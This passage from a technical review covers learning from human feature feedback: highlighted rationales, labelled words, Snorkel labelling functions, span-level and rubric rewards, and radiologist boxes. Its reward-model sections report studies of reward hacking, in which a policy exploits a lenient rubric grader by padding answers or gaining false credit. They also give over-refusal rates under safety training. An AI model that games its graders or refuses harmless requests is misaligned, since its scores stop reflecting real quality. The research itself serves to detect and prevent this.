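Zaidan and colleagues also kept a random fraction of the highlights in every review, which worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in the same fraction of the reviews. Removing highlights at random imitates an annotator who gives up early, although a real annotator would probably skip the least noticeable phrases.

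The text outside the highlights was useful too. Accuracy fell when the researchers deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, but it fell further when they trained on those phrases alone. A method that hides all the unhighlighted text would therefore have discarded useful evidence.

All these highlights came from one person. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) replaced the constraints with a statistical model of how a particular annotator chooses what to highlight, and accuracy improved for every annotator. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that highlights generated by software helped as much as human ones, so on film reviews the benefit does not depend on a person reading each text.

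### Smaller gains with neural networks

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested highlights on three tasks with BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text. In MultiRC, the network decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. In FEVER, it decides whether a snippet from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. In E-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

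They first showed a trained network only the highlighted parts of the MultiRC passages. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the highlights must have left out some distracting text. But their breakdown of the results implies that hiding the other text corrected a wrong prediction in about 13% of cases and made a correct one wrong in about 7%.

Carton and colleagues then damaged the highlights at random. The advantage over the full text disappeared when about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and E-SNLI, the highlights were apparently useful only if they kept more than 90% of their words. In this test, a missing word is absent from the network's input, while an extra word can at most distract from the relevant ones. The researchers did not test damaged highlights during training, where the effect could be different.

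They trained a model with two parts. The first selects words, and the second predicts the label from the selected words. In the standard version, the first part learns to copy the human highlights word by word. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Labels only | Copying the highlights | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

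Copying the highlights lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The best variants tagged words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones, so the second part could still use a word that the first part had missed. On MultiRC and E-SNLI, training also penalised missing a highlighted word more heavily than selecting an extra one. On MultiRC and FEVER, the model selected whole sentences. The gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. The results come from the best of 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for E-SNLI, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

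Carton and colleagues also tried ignoring highlights that led the network to a wrong answer. This did not help on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two tasks, possibly because it left fewer highlights to learn from.

### Highlights on shifted tests

As with images, highlights may be more useful when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues used two methods to train BERT and a similar network, ELECTRA, on 1,200 of the highlighted film reviews. In the joint method, one network learns to predict both the label and the highlights. In the extraction method, one network extracts words from the review and another predicts the label from only those words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

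| Test texts | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Film reviews, revised | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews, SST-2 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
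| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

The extraction method gained between 5 and 16 points on product and restaurant reviews but lost a little on tweets. Differences in vocabulary may explain this, because 78% of the highlighted words also appear in the Yelp reviews and only 31% in the tweets. But only 46% appear in the Amazon reviews, where the gains were large.

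With the joint method, BERT reached 85.3% on Amazon reviews and 77.8% on tweets when a quarter of the reviews had highlights, more than when all of them did. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that combining the two losses has an effect similar to choosing better training settings. They did not train on random highlights, the control that revealed such an effect in visual question answering, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the words people marked.

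They also repeated the method of Zaidan and colleagues and found gains of 18 to 19 points on Amazon and Yelp reviews. However, they fixed its settings in advance, and the baseline trained only on labels did barely better than guessing on those reviews. On film reviews this baseline reached 75.2%, whereas Zaidan and colleagues had reached 86.9% with fewer training reviews. The highlights would probably have improved a better-tuned baseline by less.

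Training with highlights on 6,318 sentence pairs from E-SNLI gave no reliable benefit. ELECTRA's F1 on sentence pairs from another collection fell from 86.5% to 81.9% with the joint method and to 77.1% with extraction. Katakkar and colleagues point out that annotators had highlighted about 80% of the vocabulary at least once, compared with 21% for film reviews. Hardly any word indicates by itself that one sentence follows from another, whereas a word like "amazing" nearly always suggests praise.

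The highlights may even have encouraged the model to treat shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other, although contradictory sentences can share words too. When one sentence did follow from the other, the two tended to share words, and this overlap was more pronounced in the highlighted words than in the full text. Katakkar and colleagues note that another team did improve results on such sentence pairs by using highlights to guide the network's attention. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still describes the evidence on training with highlights as mixed.

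### Words labelled with a class

A labelled feature, such as "puck" for hockey, applies wherever the word occurs, unlike a highlight and much like a feature named in discriminative feature feedback. Druck and colleagues had software propose words, which a person assigned to a class or discarded. If the person assigned "puck" to hockey, the researchers assumed that 90% of the documents containing "puck" were about hockey. They trained the model to match this share, using only unlabelled documents.

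For each labelled word $k$, let $\hat p_k(y)$ be the assumed share of class $y$ among the documents that contain the word, and let $p_k(y)$ be the model's average predicted probability for that class in the same documents. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_k \sum_y \hat p_k(y) \log \frac{\hat p_k(y)}{p_k(y)} + \sum_j \frac{\theta_j^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where the $\theta_j$ are the model's weights and σ controls how strongly training discourages large ones. If the model gives hockey an average probability of 60% in documents with "puck", that word adds 0.23 to the first term. At 90%, it adds nothing. Because the target is an average, the model can still classify a particular document that mentions a puck as being about baseball.

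The second term lets the model learn from unlabelled words. "Goal" often occurs in the same documents as "puck", and the term penalizes two moderate weights less than one large weight, so "goal" also becomes evidence for hockey. In a test with a simulated annotator, this training reached an F1 score of 0.915 in telling baseball from hockey, compared with 0.779 for a direct vote of the labelled words.

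Druck and colleagues then timed three people on three pairs of topics. Labelling 100 words was on average 3.7 times as fast as labelling 100 documents, and the final models trained on word labels were one percentage point more accurate. After 90 seconds of labelling by one person, the model trained on word labels reached 90% accuracy on baseball and hockey, while the model trained on the same person's document labels was still close to guessing.

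These results did not require careful word labels. Only 62% of people's labels agreed with those of a program that knew the true class of every document and accepted only strongly predictive words. For the person who reached 90% in 90 seconds, agreement on that task was 54%. Many of the extra words people chose were moderately relevant, so these results show tolerance of weak evidence more than of plain mistakes.

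Film reviews were much harder. The simulated annotator accepted only about five of the 50 proposed words, and the F1 score was 0.623, no better than the score from training on about 20 labelled reviews. Words such as "puck" indicate a topic, but words of praise are a weaker guide to a reviewer's verdict, because a critic can praise the acting in a film and still advise people to avoid it.

### Rules that vote on labels

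A labelling function is a rule, usually a few lines of code, that gives an example a label or abstains. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) used such rules to build training sets without labelling examples by hand. In one application, the rules label sentences by whether they state that a genetic mutation causes a trait. A rule can search for a phrase, check a database or do both.

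*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete system for this work and gives an example about drug side effects. One rule checks whether the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease. If the chemical comes first, the rule votes that the chemical causes the disease. If the disease comes first, it votes against. If the word is missing, it abstains.

A majority vote of several imperfect rules can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose three rules vote on every example, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

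A simple majority works less well when the rules differ in quality. With one rule that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so following the good rule alone would be better. The best weight for an independent rule with accuracy α is $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, which gives the good rule 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so the two weaker rules together can't outvote it.

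### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The developer doesn't know these accuracies, but can estimate them from how often the rules agree. Two independent rules that are each right 70% of the time agree when both are right (49% of examples) or both are wrong (9%), so they agree on 58%. With three rules, the calculation also works backwards. Let $c_{12}$ be the share of examples on which rules 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, and define $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ in the same way. The accuracy of rule 1 then satisfies

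$$(2\alpha_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Here each $c$ is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, so $2\alpha_1 - 1$ is 0.4 and the accuracy is 70%. An accuracy of 30% would fit equally well, so the method must also assume that the rules are usually better than guessing.

Ratner and colleagues use a more general calculation that allows for abstentions and finds the accuracies and voting rates that make the observed votes most probable. The software then gives each example a probability instead of a definite label. If the votes imply an 80% probability that a sentence describes a causal link, the training loss is 0.8 times the loss for "yes" plus 0.2 times the loss for "no". Labels from weak rules therefore have less influence on training.

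The final model can also classify examples that no rule covers. In *Snorkel*, none of the 33 rules for chemicals and diseases applied to a sentence about muscle weakness "after magnesium administration", but a network trained on the rules' labels still recognised the link between magnesium and the weakness.

To test whether the estimated accuracies helped, Ratner and colleagues reused sets of rules that developers had applied in a fixed order, so each example got its label from the first rule that gave one. They changed only how the software combined the rules. They trained one model on hand-tuned features and another on features from an LSTM, a network that processes text in order. The table gives F1 in percent.

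| Task | Rules | Hand-tuned, fixed order | Hand-tuned, estimated accuracies | LSTM, fixed order | LSTM, estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in news articles | 40 | 35.1 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Mutations and traits | 146 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Interactions between genes | 7 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 37.2 | 42.2 |

The gains were consistent but modest. In the news task, the rules disagreed on only 0.15% of the examples, so resolving conflicts cannot explain much of the improvement there. Most of that improvement probably came from giving less weight to labels from unreliable rules.

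According to *Snorkel*, estimating the rules' accuracies helps most when each example gets a moderate number of votes. When there are few votes, the rules rarely disagree, and when there are very many, a simple majority is usually right. Across five applications, using estimated accuracies improved the labels by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points over a simple majority. In a user study, specialists who wrote rules built models 2.8 times as fast as specialists who labelled by hand for seven hours, and their models performed 45.5% better on average.

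### When rules share their errors

The 78.4% in the voting example holds only if the rules make errors independently. The table shows how often a simple majority is right when three rules are each 70% accurate but their errors are correlated.

| Relation between the rules | Majority right, % |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 78.4 |
| Identical votes on a random half of the examples, independent errors on the rest | 74.2 |
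| Two of the three rules always vote the same way | 70.0 |
| Errors always occur in exactly two rules at once | 55.0 |

If two of the three rules are copies of each other, they decide every vote, and the third makes no difference. If errors always come in pairs, the two wrong rules outvote the correct one each time, so the majority does worse than a single rule.

Copies also distort the accuracy estimates. With two identical rules and one independent rule, $c_{12}$ is 1 and the other two values are 0.16. The formula gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third rule an accuracy of 58%, although all three are right 70% of the time. *Snorkel* gives a more extreme case with five identical rules that are no better than chance and five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. The calculation rates the identical rules at 100% and the independent ones at 50%, because the identical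 rules always agree with each other, while the independent ones occasionally disagree.

People often write related rules, for instance by searching for slightly different versions of the same phrase. The Snorkel system therefore looks for pairs of rules whose votes are more alike than they would be if the rules were independent, and adjusts for them. When its developers pooled 125 rules that user-study participants had written for finding married couples in text, this adjustment raised F1 to 56.6%, compared with 50.0% for the best participant's rules alone. Users can also declare a relationship themselves, such as one rule correcting another. Ratner and colleagues gained 2.3 points in F1 from declared relationships on a task of finding disease names.

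### How far one mistake spreads

In the film reviews, a misplaced highlight makes one of about 13,700 constraints wrong, and the review keeps its correct label. In the news task, 40 rules labelled about two million examples, an average of about 50,000 per rule. If such a rule is wrong a fifth of the time, it mislabels about 10,000 examples, and usually no other rule labels them.

A rule's errors also tend to follow a pattern that the final model can learn. The rule that looks for "causes" would vote for a causal link in "magnesium rarely causes weakness" and in every other sentence with the same wording. The mathematical guarantee for data programming excludes this problem by assuming that the text contains no information about the true label beyond what the votes provide. Here the word "rarely" does contain such information, so more unlabelled sentences would only add examples of the same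 mistake. Someone who finds the mistake, however, can correct all the affected labels by changing one line of code, whereas an annotator's bad highlighting habit may have to be corrected separately in hundreds of documents.

Feedback can have an even more direct effect when users edit a trained model. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, which sorts emails and shows users how much each word contributes to the result. Users can raise or lower a word's weight, and the change immediately applies to every email containing that word.

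Teso and colleagues also list methods for editing a model through rules. One, FROTE, changes the training data to reflect the user's edited rules. Another, Overlay, leaves the model unchanged and applies the rules to its output. Suppose a bank wants to lower the minimum age in the earlier loan rule from 24 to 21. A model retrained on changed data may learn the new limit only approximately, especially if few applicants are close to it. A rule applied to the output can enforce the limit exactly. It would also enforce a mistyped limit, but deleting the rule restores the old behaviour without retraining. Methods of this kind usually assume that the expert's feedback is of high quality, so it is especially important that users can easily reverse a change.

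## Region marks and rules in reward models

A reward model scores the output of another model, which is then trained to get higher scores. Developers use reward models when no simple program can check the output, as with long answers or generated pictures. The reward model takes that output as its input, so an annotator who marks a false sentence in an answer or a sixth finger in a picture is giving the reward model feature feedback.

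Mistakes in this feedback can also change the output that the reward model scores, because a model in training shifts its output towards whatever scores well, including anything the reward model overrates. A bird classifier's errors, by contrast, don't change the photographs it judges. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

### Faulty spans in written answers

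In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in answers that a small language model had written from supplied passages. The annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent spans and spans with false or unverifiable facts, and noted whether the answer as a whole left out information.

Two people annotated 300 of the answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (pieces between commas or semicolons) when judging relevance, and on 92% of sentences when judging facts. Wu and colleagues therefore used coarser labels, counting a whole segment as faulty if a marked span overlapped it. They also discarded relevance marks shorter than five words, many of which came from overly strict annotators.

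They trained a separate reward model for each type of error. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, the total reward for an answer is

$$R = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_{k,j}$$

where $R_{k,j}$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that type of error. The relevance and fact models give 1 to a good segment and −1 to a faulty one, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. Each score arrives at the end of its segment. In one example, an answer begins with the false claim that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature there. The relevant but false sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the true one gets 0.8. A single low score for the whole answer would not show which sentence was wrong.

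For comparison, the same annotators ranked whole answers, which took about as long (six minutes per question). Wu and colleagues then trained an ordinary reward model on the rankings. The table shows results on test questions.

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences, % | Sentences without factual errors, % | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 51.3 | 74.9 | −0.053 |
| One overall score | 48.2 | 78.1 | 0.101 |
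| Scores for marked errors | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.139 |

These figures favour the model in the last row because they come from the same reward models that trained it. But people who checked 200 answers also found fewer errors of both kinds. They judged the answers from the model trained on marked errors more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They judged overall quality better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference of only 12 answers, which could be chance.

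The overall reward model was also weak, predicting people's choice between two answers 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing where the errors were.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of location better. An existing toxicity detector scored text either once at the end or after every sentence. With a single score, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity score. With a score after every sentence, each sentence's reward was the resulting drop in toxicity. Suppose an empty text scores 0 and the scores after three sentences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0.1, which add up to −0.5, while the single reward is 0.5. The two totals always differ by the same amount, so the sentence rewards add only information about where the toxicity arose. The toxicity of the worst of four samples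 averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards.

Later work uses marked spans without a separate reward model. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), annotators marked the spans they liked and disliked and explained why. The model rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and each pair of successive versions became a training example. This worked better than training on choices between two whole answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies good and bad marks to the work of coding agents. Its spans are very coarse, each covering everything the agent did for one user request. Giving bad spans less weight in ordinary training cannot explicitly push a model away from them, so the method uses a loss that also makes them less likely.

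### Clicks on generated pictures

For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had annotators assess about 18,000 pictures that models had generated from short descriptions. Annotators clicked on implausible places, such as distorted hands, and separately on places that did not match the description. They also marked the words in the description that the picture did not match and gave each picture four overall scores.

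Software turned each click into a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, which covers less than 1% of a square picture. It then averaged three annotators' maps into a heat map, so a spot marked by only one annotator has a value of one third. Annotation took about 3,000 hours, or ten minutes per picture for the three annotators together.

For about 85% of the pictures, the three annotators' scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Liang and colleagues give no such figure for the clicks, but they noticed that annotators marked faces and hands more than necessary. Averaging does not remove a habit that all three annotators share, so the researchers kept giving them feedback to make them less strict. Mismatches between the description and the picture were also difficult to mark. If the description mentions a cat that isn't in the picture, there is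 no obvious place to click, and annotators were supposed to mark only the word.

A network trained on this feedback predicted the implausible regions moderately well, with a correlation of 0.56 between its maps and people's. For mismatches the correlation was only 0.21, possibly because the marks were noisier. The network found 34% of the words that people had marked as wrong.

Liang and colleagues used the predicted maps to repair pictures. They turned a map into a mask, enlarged it slightly, had the image generator Muse repaint the masked area several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They showed successful examples but did not measure how often the repair works.

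The researchers measured the effect of selecting training data using the predicted scores, not the maps. Muse made eight pictures for each of 12,564 descriptions, and the researchers trained it further on the best picture for each description if its plausibility score was high enough. In comparisons on 100 new descriptions, people preferred the retrained model's picture 52% of the time and the original model's 17% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores are useful, but it doesn't show whether the clicks help.

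Later papers use the maps more directly. *RPO* (2025) gives a map of mismatches to a model that writes short editing instructions, such as changing a red dog to yellow. *ImageDoctor* (2025) predicts flaw maps from the same collection and uses them to reward individual regions when training image generators.

### Safety rules as rewards

A rule can also supply the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke an example safety policy from OpenAI researchers into simple propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then specify which combinations of propositions are best for each kind of request. For example, a request for criminal advice should get a brief, polite refusal, while a harmless question that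 mentions crime should get an answer.

Let $\phi_i$ be the grader's probability for proposition $i$ (or for a combination of propositions). The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To find the weights $w_i$, the software compares responses that the rules rank differently. It adds a loss of $\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$ for each pair, which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a polite refusal has 0.2, the loss is 1.3. Weights that subtract 1 from the harmful answer and add 1 to the refusal bring it to zero.

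The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. They compared the rules with whole-response ratings from annotators who knew the policy well. The table gives the percentages of unsafe answers and needless refusals, as judged by people and by software.

| Training | Unsafe, people | Needless refusals, people | Unsafe, software | Needless refusals, software |
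|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| With human safety ratings | 0.0 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| With rules | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and caused few needless refusals. Training on human ratings made the model safer still, but it then refused about one in seven harmless requests. Much of this over-refusal may come from how the researchers collected the ratings. Their first model trained on the ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that annotators had rated poorly. The table shows the results after the researchers added more harmless prompts with poorly rated refusals.

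The smallest of four graders judged 43.8% of propositions correctly and the largest 93.6%. Training with a smaller grader left the model about as safe but made it refuse more harmless requests, so the grader's mistakes pushed the model toward refusing instead of cancelling out.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Newer systems often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A grader checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Unlike a labelling function, a criterion in plain language needs a grader to interpret it, so either the criterion or the grader can be wrong.

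Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two kinds of error. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three much stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader judged an answer to have newly met, and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected.

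| Grader and subject | Wrongly credited before training, % of all verdicts | Wrong share of new credits during training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Weak, science | 19.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

The two columns of percentages can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. But as training went on, a growing share of the model's gains came from the weak grader's mistakes, which shows why a grader's accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to its safety as a reward. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

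Most errors were of a few simple kinds. In 36% of the wrong credits, the grader accepted a partial match, such as a drug alone when the criterion asked for the drug and its maximum dose. In another 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar fault by deleting passages from answers. A grader could still award credit after the content that had earned it was gone.

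The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when the checkers' scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside checker. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

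In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the grader a known bias so they could see when a model begins to exploit it. This setup is the counterpart of the decoy digits for this problem.

### Rubrics that leave things out

Training with a stronger grader does not correct the flaws in a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three strong models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The trained model's answers won on 85.8% of prompts when the comparison used the rubric, but the original model's answers won on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

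The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. A model can meet the first kind of criterion by adding more material. Per-pixel cross-entropy has the same gap because it ignores attribution outside the mask. This evidence is correlational, and software wrote the rubrics. In HealthBench, the second kind of criterion had 22.5% of the weight.

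In earlier work, Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, which penalized irrelevant material. Answers became about three quarters longer and copied large parts of the passages.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with length in *Judging the Judges*. When they trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the accurate grader in the other study, the share of answers that reached a limit of 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it was 43%. Adding the missing rule, an explicit penalty for length, reduced this to 0.2%, and the score on a medical test rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

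Badly written criteria mislead people as well. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% with rubrics written by a model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on a literal reading of the request rewards beginners' word lists, even if the context shows that the user is advanced. The paper also warns against splitting criteria into the smallest possible parts, though this seems an obvious remedy for graders that pass answers meeting only half of a compound criterion.

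Some criteria are vague. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two non-specialists applied rubrics to pictures of objects used by blind people. Their agreement was 0.88 for Braille notetakers but 0.64 for guide canes, where 1 is full agreement. Rewording could settle some of the disagreements, but others arose because a criterion could be read in more than one way.

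### When graders disagree

The choice of grader alone can change the result of training. Liu and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics and five different graders. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training.

Training on the average of two graders' scores produced a model that scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 for models trained on each grader alone. When Liu and colleagues left out the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. In their training method, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average, so giving a disputed answer the average score removes its influence. Carton and colleagues had gained nothing by ignoring suspect highlights, perhaps because their supply of highlights was fixed, whereas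 a model in training can always write more answers.

The best version, which also gave more weight to a grader that was more certain of its rating, reached 0.364. However, GPT-4o-mini graded the test and was also one of the two graders used to train that version, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. On a science test, the best combination beat the best single grader by only 0.6 percentage points.

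*RAR^2* (2026) instead looks for disagreement within one grader. It repeats every verdict several times, estimates how reliable each criterion is, and drops the unreliable ones, which improved results on three benchmarks. But repetition only reveals mistakes that vary. A grader that always gives credit for meeting half of a compound criterion will look perfectly reliable, just as identical labelling functions do.

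*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests how much the pattern of errors matters by deliberately corrupting a grader's verdicts. Its method adapts a statistical technique from exam research, which estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and applies it to rubric criteria. The paper measures how closely, in percent, the training signal from corrupted verdicts matches the signal from clean ones. When random errors affected 30% of the criteria, the method improved the match by an average of 5.1 points over the ordinary rubric score. When they affected all the criteria equally, it made the match 0.8 points worse, presumably because no criterion was more trustworthy than the others.

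Developers can also make rubric errors harder to exploit without finding them first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model cannot keep optimising against the same list. Random removal cannot add a missing criterion, so it does not directly protect against a rubric that never mentions false statements. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts.

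## Studies with specialists and other real annotators

In most of the experiments described so far, software drew the marks, or researchers deliberately corrupted some of the marks in a good set. In fewer studies, specialists drew the marks or researchers observed people as they gave feedback.

### Boxes from radiologists

Faruqui and Dubey trained classifiers on 15,000 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. Their guidance loss penalises attribution outside each abnormality's own boxes but doesn't require attribution to fill them.

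When an image had several boxes for one finding, Faruqui and Dubey merged them into a single region. If two radiologists disagree about the extent of a lesion, the region covers everything that either marked. Merging suits this loss, which works better with boxes that are too large than with boxes that are too small.

They also averaged the loss within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities. Suppose a batch contains nine enlarged aortas with a loss of 0.2 each and one thickened pleura with a loss of 0.8. The plain average is 0.26, so the rare finding has little effect on it, while averaging by abnormality first gives 0.5.

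The table compares training without guidance to training with the strongest guidance tested. Micro-F1 is the F1 score computed from the pooled decisions on all 14 findings. EfficientNet-B1 is a convolutional network, and the other three models are transformers.

| Network | Attribution inside boxes, unguided | Attribution inside boxes, guided | Micro-F1, unguided | Micro-F1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
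| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Guidance changed the maps greatly but had little effect on the diagnoses. Even at a tenth of the full strength, 42% to 55% of the attribution fell inside the boxes. Micro-F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 among the guided versions of each network, and Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so most of the differences in F1 could be chance. At full strength, ViT-B/32 found more of the abnormalities (recall rose from 0.594 to 0.688), but a smaller share of its positive findings were correct (precision fell from 0.675 to 0.561).

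Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM maps for both training and scoring. Friedrich and colleagues had found that a penalty on Grad-CAM maps looks far more effective when its effect is also measured with Grad-CAM, so the gain in localisation is probably overstated. Faruqui and Dubey accept that their scores show agreement with the boxes but do not prove that the models rely on the marked tissue. The test X-rays also came from the same collection as the training X-rays, so the results do not show whether the guided models would do better at another hospital.

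Guidance helped least when a box was much smaller than a cell of the model's map, as with some pleural thickening. In ViT-B/32, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Attribution could also move into the marked region without reaching more of the individual boxes. For ViT-B/16, the share of boxes that contained strong attribution rose only from 0.539 to 0.548. In a patient with three nodules, for example, a model can satisfy the loss by concentrating attribution on one.

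### Radiologists who disagree

Merging the boxes discards information about who drew them. In *MAGI*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues instead tried to learn each annotator's habits without records of who made which mark.

1. Each annotator gets a list of numbers, random at first, which training adjusts until it describes how that person marks.
2. A network takes the image, a consensus of the available marks and one annotator's numbers, and draws the mark that this annotator would make.
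3. The software pairs each real mark with the most similar drawn one, using no drawn mark twice, and training makes the members of each pair more alike.
4. The guidance loss compares the classifier's attribution map with the drawn marks of all the annotators, including those who skipped the image.

Suppose an image has two real marks, a tight one and a generous one. The tight mark will probably match what a cautious annotator would draw, and the generous mark what a liberal annotator would draw. The network then supplies the marks that the other annotators would have made.

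Let $\hat E_u$ be the mark drawn for annotator $u$ and $a$ the attribution map. For one image, the guidance loss is

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_u w_u \lVert \hat E_u - a \rVert_1, \qquad \sum_u w_u = 1$$

Training also learns the weights $w_u$, and the loss falls as more weight goes to the annotators whose marks are closest to the model's map. These may not be the most careful annotators, who should get the most weight. For example, if three annotators' marks are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the map, equal weights give a loss of 0.33, and putting all the weight on the first annotator gives 0.2. If the model relies on a shortcut, the closest marks could be the ones that include it.

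Zhang and colleagues tested the method on lung scans that up to four radiologists had marked (100 training images) and on pancreas scans (40 training images). To imitate careless marking, they also added random errors along the boundary of every mark. The table includes RES-G, the loss that Gao and colleagues designed to tolerate bad outlines. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Pancreas, accuracy | Pancreas, F1 | Lung, accuracy | Lung, F1 |
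|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.1 | 90.2 | 66.4 | 63.5 |
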